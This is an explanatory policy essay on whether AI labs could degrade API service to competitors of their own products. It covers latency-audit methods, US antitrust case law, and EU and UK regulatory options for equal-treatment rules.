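Suppose a company sells a code editor built on a lab's model. The lab launches its own editor in March, and by April the company's users are complaining about slow answers. The timing is very weak evidence that the lab deliberately slowed its competitor's service. The lab's launch may have filled its data centres and slowed everyone down, or the company's engineers may have started sending longer requests.

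Besanson's test, which sends identical requests at the same time, can rule out some of these explanations. The most useful version compares the accounts of the coding company, the lab's own editor, and a noncompeting API customer on the same price tier, such as a maker of travel software. The table gives invented results for the time within which 95% of requests finish.

| Account | Before the launch | After the launch |
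|---|---|---|
| Coding company | 8.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Travel company, same tier | 8.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Lab's own editor | 7.6 seconds | 7.8 seconds |

The travel company's extra second is probably due to congestion. But the coding company now waits 20% longer than the travel company, although both send identical requests through the same API. Besanson and Celani suggest flagging gaps of more than about 15% that last for seven days, unless the lab has documented an objective reason. This gap would be flagged if it lasted that long and the lab had documented no such reason.

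The comparison with the lab's own editor is harder to interpret. The gap has grown from 5% before the launch to 38%, but the editor may run closer to the model or use stored results that the API can't. If responses to the travel company had also slowed to 10.8 seconds, the lab would have favoured its own product over all its API customers without singling out its rival. Equal-treatment rules would still apply, because they cover differences between how the lab serves outside customers and its own products, but the outcome would depend on how much of the gap the lab could explain by cost or design.

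Besides speed, the tester should count errors, timeouts and refusals for exceeding a usage limit, and note how much text each account can send and when each new model arrives. A lab could keep answers fast and still hurt the editor by refusing one request in twenty at busy times.

Small samples can mislead. In a test of 200 requests, only the slowest ten lie beyond the 95% mark, so a brief network fault could create the whole gap. A regulator would want thousands of requests over several months. It should also check real traffic, because a lab that recognised the test accounts could give them good service.

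Outside measurements can show that the coding company got worse service, but a regulator would need access to the lab's internal records to prove that the difference was unjustified. The strongest evidence would be a change to the queueing software, made around the launch, that lowered the priority of a group of competing editors. If the regulator instead found from the logs that an automatic limit applied to any customer whose traffic had doubled, and the travel company's traffic hadn't, the lab would have a good defence.

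### What American antitrust law allows

The coding company would struggle to win in an American court even with good measurements. The Supreme Court has said since 1919 that a private company may generally choose whom it does business with, and it applied this principle to a monopolist in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law made it give competing phone companies access. A customer of one competitor alleged that Verizon filled the competitors' orders late or not at all to discourage people from switching. The Court held that the alleged conduct did not break antitrust law.

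The Court's reasons also apply to AI. Forcing companies to share what makes them successful may discourage them and their rivals from investing, judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms of service, and making competitors deal with each other can help them collude. But the Court also relied on the fact that telephone regulators were already supervising Verizon and had penalised it. No regulator supervises how Anthropic divides its computing capacity between Claude Code and outside editors, so that part of the reasoning is weaker here.

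There are exceptions, and a lab's customers would have to fit their case into one of them:

| Case or doctrine | What made a refusal unlawful | How it might apply to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* (1985) | The owner of three ski mountains ended a long-standing joint ticket with a smaller rival and wouldn't sell it lift tickets even at full price | A lab ends a profitable supply deal with a startup that is willing to keep paying |
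| *Otter Tail* (1973) | A power company refused to supply or carry electricity for towns that wanted to run their own systems | A lab refuses a rival a service it already sells to others |
| *Lorain Journal* (1951) | A newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also used a local radio station | A lab supplies only customers that avoid other labs' models |
| Essential facilities, a lower-court doctrine | A monopolist denied access to something that rivals needed and couldn't duplicate | No workable substitute for the lab's model exists |

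Windsurf's case looks closer to *Aspen Skiing* than to *Trinko*, because Anthropic had voluntarily sold it Claude and Windsurf wanted to keep buying. But in *Trinko* the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law, and some lower courts now require proof that a refusal made no business sense except as a way to harm competition. Not wanting to supply OpenAI would probably count as a business reason. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the essential-facilities doctrine, which would be hard to use while several labs sell similar models.

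A customer must also show that the lab has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market, and Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of business spending on models at 40% at the end of 2025. A customer could argue for a narrower market, such as models good enough to run coding agents, but the lab would argue that it has competitors there too.

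Rivals who complain about a lab's cheap subscriptions face a separate obstacle. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a supplier with no antitrust duty to deal doesn't break antitrust law merely by leaving rivals too small a margin between its wholesale and retail prices. The rivals would have to show that the retail price was itself unlawfully low, which normally means below cost.

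Antitrust cases are also too slow. Besanson estimates that they take five to ten years, whereas Windsurf lost and regained access to Claude within about six weeks.

Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a new law from Congress. The FTC could try to write a neutrality rule under its power over "unfair methods of competition", but they expect the rule would be challenged in court. A federal appeals court struck down federal net neutrality rules in January 2025 because the Federal Communications Commission lacked the authority to make them, which shows the risk of regulating without a clear statute. Labs could also adopt neutrality voluntarily, but they have little reason to without government pressure.

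The closest federal bills were written for other platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2022, which never became law, would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models. The Open App Markets Act, which senators introduced again in 2025, concerns app stores. Its clause on using developers' private information to compete with them reappears in the Vanderbilt draft. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler were still urging Congress and the states to enact neutrality rules for models. Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to do so in the current political climate, and advises developers to beware. States may have room to act, since California's net neutrality law survived a challenge in a federal appeals court in 2022.

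### The EU and the UK

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union can act before anyone proves harm. The act sets duties for "gatekeepers", the companies that control important digital services. But it applies only to listed types of service, which include search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants but not general-purpose AI models.

In April 2026 the European Commission decided against amending the DMA. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a decision not to extend it to generative AI. They are right that the Commission added no new category, but the DMA's existing duties already apply to AI built into a designated service, such as Google Search, as the Commission's *DMA Review* explains. The *DMA Review* also lists gatekeepers favouring their own AI services among its concerns. The Commission is also considering whether to designate some AI services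 as virtual assistants.

Designation as a virtual assistant under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would suit ChatGPT better than an API. The DMA requires gatekeepers to give outside services the same access to a designated assistant's features as their own services get. That could help a tutoring company whose exercises appear inside ChatGPT, but it would do much less for a code editor that buys access to GPT models. The DMA's general duty to offer businesses fair terms of access would not cover the editor's purchases, because it applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks.

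On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). They have six months to comply with duties that include making it easier for customers to switch providers, and can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Many businesses buy Claude through these clouds, so they may find it easier to switch. The designations do not require Anthropic to treat Cursor and Claude Code alike. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, is considering a further rule that would help customers use several clouds at once.

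Ordinary EU competition law also goes further than American law. It treats a margin squeeze by a dominant company as a possible abuse in itself, even if the company's retail price isn't below cost. Regulators can act faster under it too. In April 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might order the company to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while an investigation continued. Meta has its own assistant on WhatsApp, so the dispute resembles one between a lab and its customers.

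OpenAI has separate duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, which addresses risks to users and society. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT's search function in August 2026, which means OpenAI must carry out risk assessments and undergo independent audits. These duties do not require OpenAI to treat competing applications equally.

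Britain's law is more flexible than the DMA. Since January 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and write rules for that company alone. In October 2025 it gave that status to Google in search, and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search decision covered Google's AI-written answers but left out the Gemini assistant.

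The authority could in principle write equal-treatment rules for one lab's API, but it would first have to find that the lab's market power was substantial and entrenched. That would be difficult while the leader keeps changing. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later.

### Objections to equal treatment

Labs may need to treat customers unequally for security. A hospital defending its network and an unknown buyer with a new account shouldn't get the same hacking tools. Equal-treatment rules allow this in principle, because the two are not in similar positions. The Vanderbilt draft words its security exception badly. It says that nothing in the law *requires* a lab to protect against fraud or security incidents, when it presumably means that nothing *prevents* it. Until lawmakers fixed this, a lab would have to rely on the word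 "reasonable". Besanson's fourth obligation is better because it would have the lab apply the same security test to competitors as to everyone else. Publishing the full test could help attackers, but the lab could show the details to an auditor in confidence.

A duty to supply rivals may also weaken the reason to invest, as the Supreme Court argued in *Trinko*. Equal treatment is milder than setting prices, because a lab could still charge as much as customers would pay. Besanson accepts part of the objection because, in his analysis, allowing a lab some advantage for its own products encourages it to build better infrastructure, so perfect equality is not the best policy. He suggests tolerating a gap of 10–15%, but he doesn't derive that range from his equations, and labs could use the allowance permanently. In the coding example, a lab could hold its rival at 10.3 seconds against the travel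 company's 9.0 for years without triggering the 15% test. A regulator could reduce this problem by investigating smaller gaps that always favour the lab.

A lab could also avoid the duty by closing its API, because the Vanderbilt rule applies to labs that sell access to outsiders. Application companies would then have fewer suppliers. A lab is most likely to close its API if its products earn far more, which is also when API customers most need protection.

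Brookings raises a more basic doubt about whether a cut-off can work at all when rivals have alternatives. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a lab may still have a "serial monopoly", a lead that lasts some months after each major release. A startup that loses the best model during those months may lose its users too. But Windsurf and Cursor both survived their disputes, so the evidence supports a limited rule better than a broad one. A minimum notice period, for example, would give a customer time to use its alternatives, which Cursor had and Windsurf didn't.

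The last objection is that nobody can audit service quality reliably, because a lab's own product adds searches and instructions that the API doesn't. Besanson would have auditors match these additions as closely as possible before measuring, and use the tolerance to allow for any remaining differences. Comparing an API customer that competes with the lab to one that doesn't avoids much of the problem, because both use the same service. But an auditor would need the lab's own records to detect a lab that serves all outsiders badly.

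Audits would cost money, and their benefits are uncertain. Besanson's illustrative gain of $40–55 billion a year depends on assumed losses per user that nobody has measured. Lawmakers could start more cheaply by requiring the largest labs to publish response times, error rates and refusals for their own products and for each API tier. Those figures would help regulators judge whether a stricter rule was worth its cost.
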